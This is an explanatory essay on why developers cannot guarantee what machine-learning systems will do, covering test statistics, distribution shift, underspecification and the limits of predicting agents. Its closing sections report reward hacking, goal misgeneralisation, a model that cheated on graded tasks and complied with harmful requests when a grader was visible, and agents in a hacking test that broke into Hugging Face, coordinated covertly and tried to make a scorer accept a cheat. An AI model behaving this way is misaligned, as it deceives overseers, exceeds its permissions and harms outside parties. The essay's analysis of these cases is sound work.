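# Why developers cannot guarantee what self-learning systems will do, and how to say so honestly

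## What is a self-learning system, and in what senses is it unpredictable?

A self-learning system is software, or a machine that runs on software, whose behaviour comes from adjusting to data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote one by one. Spam filters, credit-scoring models, chatbots and many robot controllers are examples. The developers of such a system, meaning the people who design, train and supply it, choose what it learns from and how it learns. They do not choose each decision it will later make, and often they cannot predict it. Such systems are usually called "unpredictable", but people use the word for several quite different conditions, and a developer who has dealt with one may still face the others.

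"Self-learning" has a narrow and a wide sense. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, define it as an ability to change behaviour while in use. Under the guidelines, a system can count as AI without that ability. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that writers often confuse self-learning with continuous learning, which goes on during operation. The wider sense covers any system that got its behaviour from data, including one that learned before delivery and has not changed since. Engineers call a system frozen once its learning has stopped.

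### A written rule and a learned one

Suppose a bank wants software to decide on small personal loans. A programmer could write a rule that approves applicants who earn at least three times the yearly repayments and have missed no payment in the past two years, and refuses everyone else. Anyone who can read the rule can work out its answer for any applicant before the program runs. The rule may still surprise its author. For example, it would approve someone who has never borrowed, if their income is high enough, because they have missed no payment. But the programmer can find the line responsible and change it.

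The learned version starts from data, such as records of 10,000 past loans that list each borrower's income, debts and years in the job, and whether the borrower repaid. The developer picks a type of model, which is essentially a formula with blanks in it. A very simple one multiplies each fact about the applicant by a number, adds up the results and approves the loan if the total passes a threshold. Nobody types in these numbers, which are called the model's parameters, or weights. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's answers with what the borrowers actually did and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. The developer then tests the finished model on, say, another 2,000 loans not used in training and counts the mistakes. After testing, the lender uses the model on applicants whose outcome nobody knows yet.

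A person can read a model with four or five parameters and see, for example, that debts count against the applicant. A neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and may have billions of parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers learn to combine these into faces, though nobody coded either step.

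Training can also work as designed and yield a rule that no competent person would have written. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research told Communications of the ACM about a model he had worked on that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying, to help decide whom to admit to hospital. It rated patients with a history of asthma as lower-risk. The pattern existed in the records because asthma patients got care faster, but it was dangerous as a rule for admission.

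The loan model uses supervised learning. Every training example includes the right answer, and the system learns a mapping from inputs to answers that it then applies to new inputs. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error without being given the right answers. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. The European Commission gives the example of a robot arm that learns to grasp objects.

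Language models, the systems inside chatbots, first learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, so the text itself supplies the answers. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct sum. In all these methods, the developer supplies examples or a reward, and the training procedure determines the behaviour.

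### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

A bank manager who calls the loan software unpredictable might mean that it gave two different answers to the same application. This is called run-to-run variation. The simple formula above cannot vary in this way, but systems that contain a language model often do, because generating text involves random choices and because of small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser) each task five times, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it consistently.

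Or the manager may mean that nobody knew how the software would treat a kind of applicant it had never processed, such as a nineteen-year-old with a huge and very recent income. The software might give the same answer on every run, but its behaviour on this new case stays unknown until such an applicant turns up or somebody thinks of testing it.

The software may also change over time. If it keeps learning from each month's repayments, an application that failed in March may pass in June, and last year's test was done on a model the bank no longer uses.

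The remaining complaint is about systems whose behaviour people can forecast but not explain. A loan officer who has watched the software for a year may guess nearly every decision without knowing why the software makes it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues call this opacity. Even the creators, with access to the code, the parameters and the training data, may be unable to work out how these combine into a decision. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a United Nations study of military AI, likewise treats predictability (whether a system does what people expect) and understandability (whether people can understand its reasons) as separate requirements. Opacity is therefore, strictly, a different fault from unpredictability, but the two are connected. Because the officer forecasts from habit, without knowing the software's reasons, the officer cannot tell when those forecasts will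 stop working.

### Frozen systems surprise their makers too

Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that unpredictability is intrinsic even to frozen systems, which stop learning after delivery, so freezing a system does not make it predictable. They give two causes.

A model can be unpredictable where its training data is thin. If the bank's records contain hardly any borrowers over seventy, the model will still produce an answer for a seventy-five-year-old, but the records did little to determine it. Another cause is overfitting, where the model treats accidents in the training records as patterns. It can learn a rule about a street from three defaults there, for example. The paper illustrates both problems with a curve drawn through points. Where the points are sparse, or where the curve bends to pass through every one, it can swing far from the true pattern, and a tiny change in the input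 can then change the output abruptly. Some frozen models also carry an internal state from one input to the next, so the same input can give different results at different times even though no parameter has changed.

The paper supports this with an argument and a drawing, not measurements, so we can't use it to estimate how often a given product will misbehave. But no step of the argument depends on learning after delivery, which is the point at issue. The paper also concedes that hand-written rules can fail to generalise if they are badly specified. Learned systems have the same problem more severely.

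Suppose the loan model is frozen and fully deterministic, so the same application always gets the same answer. The developer can predict the answer to any one application by running the model, but checking every possible application this way can be infeasible. If the form has twenty fields with twenty possible values each, there are about 10²⁶ different applications, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than three billion years. Some properties of some models can be checked without listing every case. Even a complete list of the model's answers would not show whether the borrowers would repay.

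*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this into a definition. Unpredictability, on its account, is always relative to somebody's means of prediction:

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\hat{p}, v)\,]$$

Here *v* is how well the system does on a case, for example 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. *F_b* is the set of forecasting methods available within a budget *b*, and *S* is a penalty for the gap between forecast and result. *Q* is the average penalty for the best forecaster in *F_b*. If the system and its surroundings are deterministic, and *F_b* includes every computable forecaster, *Q* is zero, since some program gets every case right. Finding that program may be intractable, so *Q* stays above zero for a developer with a real budget.

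Unpredictability due to chance is different, because no amount of resources can remove it. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Under this definition, people forecast whether the system will succeed, not what it will output. That suits systems from which users want something new. In comments collected for *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), some crowdworkers even associated slight unpredictability with a better or more powerful AI. A system that always fails has a *Q* of zero, so predictability alone does not make a system good.

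### One decision and the overall rate

A developer can estimate how many mistakes a system will make without knowing which cases it will get wrong. If the loan model got 100 of its 2,000 test cases wrong, the bank can expect about 50 mistakes in the next 1,000 similar applications. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes the same pattern in language models, where developers can use the scale of training to forecast a model's average error at predicting text but struggle to foresee its particular abilities and outputs.

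However, an overall success rate can hide how predictable a system's failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that all perform at 62.5% on average. One does worse as the road gets more winding, so its owner can check a map before deciding whether to take the car. For another, neither bends nor fog helps much in predicting performance. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random just as often. The average can also hide who is affected by the errors. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued in *Communications of the ACM* that a model may be 95% accurate because of noise that affects everybody, or because it works perfectly for white men but only half the time for women and minorities.

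A decision about a person may depend on which of several equally good models the developer happened to keep. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) compares 100 models that predict whether a person will reoffend. The models all agree about one person but split over another, so picking a model at random would make the second person's prediction effectively random.

A later study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), shows that when several models perform about equally well and any of them could plausibly be used, how much they disagree depends on how their errors are spread across people. Suppose 100 models each misjudge a fifth of the people. They never disagree if they all misjudge the same fifth, but if the errors are spread evenly, every person gets the wrong answer from 20 of the 100. Once the developer picks one model and freezes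 it, each person gets the same answer every time, so the decision looks much firmer than it is.

### Predicting, explaining, controlling, guaranteeing

Predicting a system means saying beforehand what it will do, or whether it will do well, whereas explaining it means saying why it did something, usually afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, and that a good explanation afterwards does not settle this.

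Control means being able to stop the system, reject its decisions or correct it. A bank that sends every loan above €20,000 to a human officer has some control over large loans without having to predict what its software will recommend. But that control is less useful if the officer cannot tell which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

A guarantee is a claim that some property will hold, together with grounds that other people can check. It need not involve predicting individual decisions. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a strong guarantee requires a specification of what counts as safe, a model of the world in which the system acts, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that modelled world. The result may be a proof or a bound on a probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes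 systems guaranteed to meet their specification from systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. Guarantees can also be divided by whether they rest on assumptions about the world.

An absolute guarantee holds always. If the last step of the loan program turns every approval above €20,000 into a referral to an officer, then the program approves no larger loan by itself, whatever values training gave the parameters. (Even this supposes that the computer executes the program correctly, so absolute guarantees belong to programs as mathematical objects more than to machines.)

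A conditional guarantee holds if its stated assumptions are true. The developer might prove that, for incomes between €10,000 and €200,000, a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal if the other entries on the form stay the same. The proof does not cover an income of €300,000.

A statistical guarantee gives a rate and a confidence level. If a system makes 100 errors in 2,000 test cases, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 6%. The 95% means that the method used to calculate the bound produces a false one no more than one time in twenty. The developer still can't promise any particular applicant a correct decision. The claim also depends on the test cases being a random sample of the kind of people who will apply.

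## Why do good test results not settle what a system will do in new cases?

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, wrote that one would like a household robot's manual to guarantee that the robot will behave in a stated way under normal operating conditions. They doubted that the makers of a learning robot could honestly give that guarantee. Their wider subject is who should answer for the damage a robot causes, but they first examine what machine learning theory allows a manufacturer to certify, and their answer applies equally to the bank's loan software.

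Marino and Tamburrini consider a guarantee to the buyer that a robot will behave properly in normal conditions. Such a guarantee could fail because the robot misbehaves in those conditions, or because nobody can say exactly which conditions count as normal. They see both as problems.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, described learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming, and asked which concepts a machine can learn this way in a reasonable number of steps. His framework became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It assumes that a correct rule exists and that a fixed source supplies random examples with correct labels. The learner produces its own rule from some of these examples. That rule is approximately correct if it disagrees with the correct one on at most a small fraction ε of future cases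 from the same source. The learner must achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky draw of examples.

The simplest version takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the learner has a finite list *H* of candidate rules and picks one that fits all *m* training examples. A bad rule, with an error rate above ε, fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any bad rule on the list survives is therefore at most |*H*| times e^(−ε*m*). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

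$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose the loan form has twenty yes/no questions, and for each question a rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer. That gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. The formula requires only 500 examples for an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

That number is small only because the list of rules is short. If the learner may use any rule based on those twenty answers, the formula requires about 14.5 million examples, although only about a million different forms exist. Without a restriction on the rules, the learner can't use past loans to judge a form it hasn't seen, because for every rule that approves the form, another refuses it and makes the same decision on every other form. So the guarantee depends on assuming, before anyone looks at the data, that the list contains a good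 rule.

Marino and Tamburrini object that developers often cannot check this assumption. Their example is a system that learns to recognise tigers from photographs. Nobody can write down the correct rule for "tiger", so nobody can confirm that the learner's list contains anything close to it. They add that real training sets contain wrong labels, which the original theory did not allow, though later versions tolerate some. Loans are harder still, because two applicants with identical forms may behave differently, and no rule based only on the form could then be right about both.

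They also object that some classes of simple rules, such as "either A and B, or C and D", are provably not PAC-learnable. That result applies when the learner must state its answer in the same form, and it depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption about computational difficulty. A learner that may use a broader form can learn these rules efficiently, which weakens the objection.

A more serious problem is that the theory measures how often a system errs, but not how much harm its errors do. Two robots might each act correctly 99.9% of the time, but one might occasionally put cups on the wrong shelf while the other might tip boiling water over a child. Both would be approximately correct to the same degree. As Marino and Tamburrini put it, PAC learning does not guarantee that the unlikely departures from the intended behaviour "will not be particularly disastrous".

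### What a test set can establish

In practice developers seldom rely on such formulas and instead count errors on a test set, as the loan model's developer did. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 shows how far the count can be trusted. If *r* is the true error rate and *r̂* is the rate observed on *n* independent random cases, then

$$P\left(|\hat{r} - r| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

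Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives the margin at 95% confidence, which is √(ln 40 / 2*n*). For 1,000 test cases it comes to 0.043, or about 4.3 percentage points. A loan model that makes 50 errors in 1,000 therefore has a true error rate somewhere between 0.7% and 9.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and shrinking it to a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million. (The inequality holds for any error rate, which makes it cautious. When errors are rare, an exact calculation gives a tighter limit.)

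One strength of this result is that the calculation requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, so it applies equally well to a neural network with billions of parameters and a formula with five. But the cases must be independent, and a thousand video frames from ten recordings of a robot in a kitchen are not. If the frames within each recording are nearly identical, the developer effectively has ten cases, and the margin for ten is about 43 points.

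The developer must also finish the model before looking at the test results. Many teams instead try dozens of versions and keep the one with the best score. If a team tests 100 versions, all finished before the test, the margin that covers all of them at once grows from 4.3 to 6.4 points. If the team keeps adjusting the model after each score, the test set gradually becomes training data and the simple formula no longer applies. Marino and Tamburrini likewise say that good test results cannot exclude poor performance on new cases, because a model can overfit the test data too. They cite an experiment on decision trees, which classify cases through a series of questions. Overfitting cut the trees' accuracy by 10–25% on most of the problems.

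A developer could try to account for disastrous errors by measuring their cost instead of counting them. Hoeffding's inequality allows this, but the margin of error grows in proportion to the largest possible cost. If a single mistake can cost up to €100,000, then 1,000 tests fix the average cost per decision only to within about €4,300. That is useless for a robot whose typical mistake costs €5, and it assumes someone has put a price on the worst case.

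### A thousand passes and no failure

Suppose the robot passes every test. If its true failure rate is *p*, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

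The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 passes without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. A robot with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests about one time in twenty.

The 0.3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, even zero. But a developer who wants to use test results alone to claim fewer than one failure in a million uses needs about three million tests without a failure. At one test a minute, day and night, that takes nearly six years. If the robot fails halfway through and the developer repairs it, the repaired robot is a different system, so strictly the count starts again.

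### The assumption that new cases resemble old ones

These calculations describe the population from which the test cases came, but the user cares about later cases. To apply the results to those cases, the developer has to assume that the test data represent them, and Marino and Tamburrini argue that this assumption is as hard to justify as any other inference from past to future. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of induction, which David Hume set out in the eighteenth century. We cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past by pointing out that it always has, because that reasoning already assumes the resemblance will continue.

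Good test results don't guarantee how bridges or aspirin will perform in new cases either, yet people rely on both. Marino and Tamburrini put learning machines in the same position as human learners and scientists. The problem of induction alone is therefore no reason to tell users nothing about what a system will do. The practical difference is that a bridge engineer also has a theory of steel, which implies that load and corrosion matter and the colour of the cars does not. The developer of a neural network often has no such theory of the model, and so cannot list in advance the changes that would matter.

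Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used for training or testing and the cases a system meets in use. Suppose the loan model gets 2% of salaried applicants wrong and 20% of self-employed ones. If nine in ten test cases are salaried, its overall error rate is 3.8%. If the bank then opens a branch where half the applicants are self-employed, the error rate there is 11%, though neither the model nor its accuracy on either group has changed. Or the mix of applicants may stay the same while a rise in interest rates makes some people default who would previously have repaid. In both situations, Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three still hold, but for a population the bank no longer serves. The same is true of PAC learning and standard conformal prediction, a method that produces sets of possible answers with a stated success rate.

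### A tested system meets new X-ray machines

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) measured such a shift. The researchers studied a Google system that scores mammograms and recommends calling a woman back for further tests if the score passes a threshold. They first ran it on the records of 115,973 women from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service, mostly from 2015 and 2016. It recommended recall for 6.5% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4% to 6.7%. Even Hoeffding's cautious margin is only 0.4 percentage points for a sample that large.

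Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team ran the system on current patients at two of those services, covering twelve sites in London. It ran silently, so its output affected nobody's care. After about two weeks, the system's recall rates were 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team then moved the threshold, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

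The early live samples contained 1,358 and 2,320 women, for which the Hoeffding margins are 3.7 and 2.8 percentage points, so the jump is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is inexact because the 6.5% is an average across five services and the team set the live thresholds separately for each service, using older data. But Kelly and colleagues attribute the excess to distribution shift over the eight years between the two sets of images. They cite newer X-ray machines, human readers who raised fewer false alarms than before, and a different mix of cases.

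A warning sign was already present in the older data, where the system had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer model, against 6.3% on the older model. Only about 4% of the women in the study had been scanned on the newer model, so its higher recall rate barely changed the overall figure.

The system could still rank cases well. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, was 0.98 for individual breasts in both periods. But the meaning of a given score had changed. A developer who promised a recall rate near 6.5% would have broken that promise within a fortnight, even though a promise of good ranking would have held.

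Shift can also make a system miss more cases. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, found that commercial systems' sensitivity, the share of brain bleeds they detect, was 7.7 percentage points lower in real use than on benchmarks.

This can happen even when patients change little. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. For the system that estimated a patient's risk of needing intensive care within a day, AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, but the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71. A slope of 1 means the estimated risks are spread out correctly, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. The decline was more closely associated with missing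 and late data than with changes in patient demographics. The study deserves less weight than the mammography work because it has a single author and anonymised systems, which would make it hard for outsiders to check.

### Small changes that flip a decision

A new case can also look almost identical to an old one and still get a different answer. This is sometimes harmless. A system with a threshold of 0.5 must treat a score of 0.499 differently from one of 0.501, and a human rule with a cut-off does the same. It is more worrying when a change too small for a person to notice moves the score a long way. Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention invisible noise added to an image and inverted letters in a text. Engineers call such a change an adversarial attack when someone makes it deliberately to cause an error.

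A simple model shows how tiny changes to an image can flip a decision. The model takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. Making each pixel 0.01 brighter where its weight is positive and 0.01 darker where it is negative raises the total by 0.001 per pixel, or 10 overall. If the decision depends on whether the total is above or below 5, that can easily flip it, though each pixel has changed by only a hundredth of its range.

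If the changes are the same size but random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.1. Random testing would therefore make this model look very stable. But the attacker doesn't choose cases at random, and a failure rate measured on random cases doesn't limit how often someone searching for failures will find one. Fernández Llorca and colleagues class adversarial attacks as violations of the assumption that test cases and real cases come from the same source. They also argue that the danger of abrupt changes grows as the relation between input and output becomes less linear, and real networks are more complicated than this sum.

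### Predicting an agent from its record

More observation might help if the observer also knew the system's goals. People predict each other in unfamiliar situations by working out goals and beliefs, and the same approach might work for a capable AI. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows mathematically how far this approach can go.

Their assumptions favour the observer. They assume that the system acts as if guided by an internal causal model of its surroundings, and that it always takes the decision with the best expected result under that model. In the environment where observers have watched it, the model is right about the effects of every decision. The observers also know those effects and can measure the result the system is trying to maximise. The assumption of an internal model has some independent support. *General agents need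 world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A loan model that scores one form at a time might have no such model.

The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, which is at either level 0 or level 1. Patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can observe directly. The AI now has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table gives the outcomes under two internal models the AI might have.

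| Patient type | Usual level | Usual outcome (A / B) | Level fixed at 1, first model (A / B) | Level fixed at 1, second model (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill / well | ill / well | ill / well |
| 2 | 0 | ill / well | ill / ill | well / ill |
| 3 | 0 | well / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
| 4 | 1 | well / well | well / well | well / well |
| 5 | 0 | ill / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
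| **Share well** | | **40% / 60%** | **20% / 80%** | **80% / 40%** |

The two models agree about ordinary patients, so watching the AI treat them cannot reveal which model it has. The models differ over types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with blood pressure at level 1. An AI with the first model will give treatment B to patients on the second drug, while an AI with the second model will give them treatment A. This is an example of underspecification, in which different models fit the same data but differ on cases outside it.

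Sometimes the record does rule a decision out. To see when, assume the worst about B, that every patient not seen at level 1 would stay ill with it once the drug fixed their blood pressure there. Then assume the best about A, that all such patients would recover with it. If B still comes out ahead, no internal model that fits the record could lead the AI to choose A. With *z* for the level the drug imposes, the condition is

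$$P_B(z, \text{well}) > P_A(z, \text{well}) + 1 - P_A(z)$$

In the example, A could still be the better treatment, because its best case is 80% (20% plus the unseen 60%) and B's worst case is 40%. B could also be better, because its best case is higher than A's worst case.

Suppose instead that 90% of ordinary patients already had blood pressure at level 1. Of all patients, 80% both had that level and recovered when given B, compared with only 10% when given A. B's worst case is then 80% and A's best case is 20%, so the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose A. With two treatments and a blood pressure that doesn't depend on the choice between them, such certainty is possible only if the new situation was already common in the old one, with more than half the observed patients at the imposed level.

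Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

Observers can predict much less when nobody knows what form the shift takes. If the system has learned that something about, say, the patients' blood pressure will be different, but not how, then observers cannot rule out any decision, however much of its past behaviour they have recorded.

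Partial knowledge of the new setting helps, though not always enough. In a variant of the example, the hospital knows that 90% of its new patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in the original group. This reduces the most that B could underperform A from 100 percentage points (no information) to 55, but the hospital still cannot rule out either treatment. Observing the system in several environments also narrows the possibilities, as does knowing something about which variables cause which.

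The bounds widen again under weaker assumptions about the system. If its internal model may be slightly wrong about familiar patients, the shortfall in the original example grows from 40 points to 55. If the system pursues a goal of its own with no known relation to the result the observers measure, they again cannot use the record to rule anything out.

These limits apply to an observer who has only a record of the system's behaviour. Someone who could inspect the internal model directly would know which of the two medical AIs was in use. Bellot and colleagues take their result as a reason to design systems with known world models or to find ways to recover the models that existing systems have learned.

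## Why does training produce behaviour that developers did not intend?

Bellot and colleagues' two medical AIs treated ordinary patients identically, although they had learned different internal models. Similarly, many different sets of parameters usually fit the same training data, and the training procedure arrives at one of them without anyone choosing it over the others.

### One training step

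Training repeats one small calculation, often a very large number of times. In its basic form, the calculation is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here *θ_t* is the set of all the model's parameters after *t* steps, and *B_t* is the next batch of training examples. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answers are on that batch. The gradient ∇*L* gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves the parameters in a direction that reduces the loss, and the learning rate *η* sets how far they move.

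A version of the simple loan model uses only two facts (1 for yes, 0 for no): whether the applicant has held the same job for five years, and whether they own their home. It approves the loan if the weighted sum, or score, is above 0.5. The target score is 1 for borrowers who repaid and 0 for those who defaulted, and the loss is the squared gap between score and target. Suppose the weights start at 0.9 for the job and −0.1 for the home, and the first borrower had both and repaid. The score is 0.8, which is 0.2 too low, and the gradient is −0.4 for each weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.04 and the score becomes 0.88. After many such steps, the weights settle at 1 and 0.

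The developer chose the records, the two facts, the formula that combines them (the architecture), the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps, but nobody chose the weights 1 and 0. Suppose that in the bank's records every borrower with a long-held job also owned a home and repaid, and every other borrower had neither and defaulted. The defaulters score 0 whatever the weights are, so training on their records changes nothing. Training on the other records changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays the same. If the weights had started at −0.1 and 0.9, they would have settled at 0 and 1. Both models fit every record perfectly, but the model with weights 1 and 0 approves a tenant with a long-held job, while the model with weights 0 and 1 refuses them.

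In practice, the starting values usually come from a random-number generator, and so does the order of the examples. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) names these as the two main ways in which the random seed, the number that starts the generator, influences a model during fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset.)

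### Identical training, different models

The tenant is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much underspecification matters in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from a single pre-trained network. Then they gave both groups stress tests, which are designed to probe behaviour that the ordinary test misses. The table shows each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

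| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

Distribution shift caused ResNet-50's average accuracy to fall from 75.9% to 19.7%. Underspecification caused the copies' scores to vary around 19.7%, with a spread more than twenty times that on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images also did not reliably predict which copies would cope best with damaged ones, so a developer who kept the copy with the best ordinary score would have had little basis for expecting it to do better on anything else.

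The same paper found the problem in systems meant for hospitals. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies produced risk estimates that were almost equally accurate for the four familiar camera types but clearly different for the fifth. The evidence from copies of a skin-condition model was weaker, because chance could explain their variation in accuracy for most skin types.

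Underspecification also occurs in models that aren't neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues show it in a textbook model of an epidemic, using simulated data that follow the model exactly. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day if *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 10, but also if *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2, so early case counts cannot distinguish the two epidemics. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first, and about 4.5% at the peak of the second. Epidemiologists can use outside evidence to tell which values are right, for example by studying how long patients stay infectious. Developers of a neural network with billions of parameters have no comparable evidence for the value of each one.

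More recent work has found large seed effects in language models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning five copies of each model on the same data with different seeds. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so a developer could have forecast the direction of the change, but its size was harder to predict. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

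Such differences can also mislead developers who compare training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual margin of error for the choice of questions, which was about 3.4 percentage points. A team that trains one model with each method may therefore mistake the effect of a lucky seed for a better method. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but gives no reason to think that this seed produced the right model.

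### Satisfying the objective without doing what was meant

Underspecification leaves a choice between models that score equally well, but sometimes the objective favours the wrong model. D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that the rest of the photograph did not show, so a model that ignored it would make more errors on those photographs. But the system is supposed to help doctors reach a judgment, so it has to work on lesions they have not yet marked.

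Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. Suppose a developer rewards a system for writing a program that sorts lists, and tests each program on three lists. A program that can sort any list passes, but so does one that only stores the three expected answers. Both earn the same reward, and the second may be easier to find, so the system may learn to store answers instead of sorting, which engineers call reward hacking.

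A system can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward was correct. For example, a delivery robot might be rewarded for reaching a green door, but trained only in buildings where that door is at the end of the corridor. Going to the green door and going to the end of the corridor would then earn the same rewards. In a building where the green door is halfway along, the robot may drive competently past it to the end of the corridor. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Better scoring of the same training runs would not help, because the scores were already correct. The developer would have to think of training the robot in buildings where the door is somewhere else.

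An experiment at Anthropic in August 2026 showed that learned misconduct can depend closely on the setting. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentator's account on Astral Codex Ten, reports that researchers deliberately trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. On safety tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But it could be led to comply with such requests if the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. A developer who tested the model only in ordinary conversation would have missed the problem.

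This also makes test results harder to interpret, because tests are graded too. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more generally that oversight of AI relies on benchmarks that models have learned to "perform for".

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working in isolation, used the board. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026),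 the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

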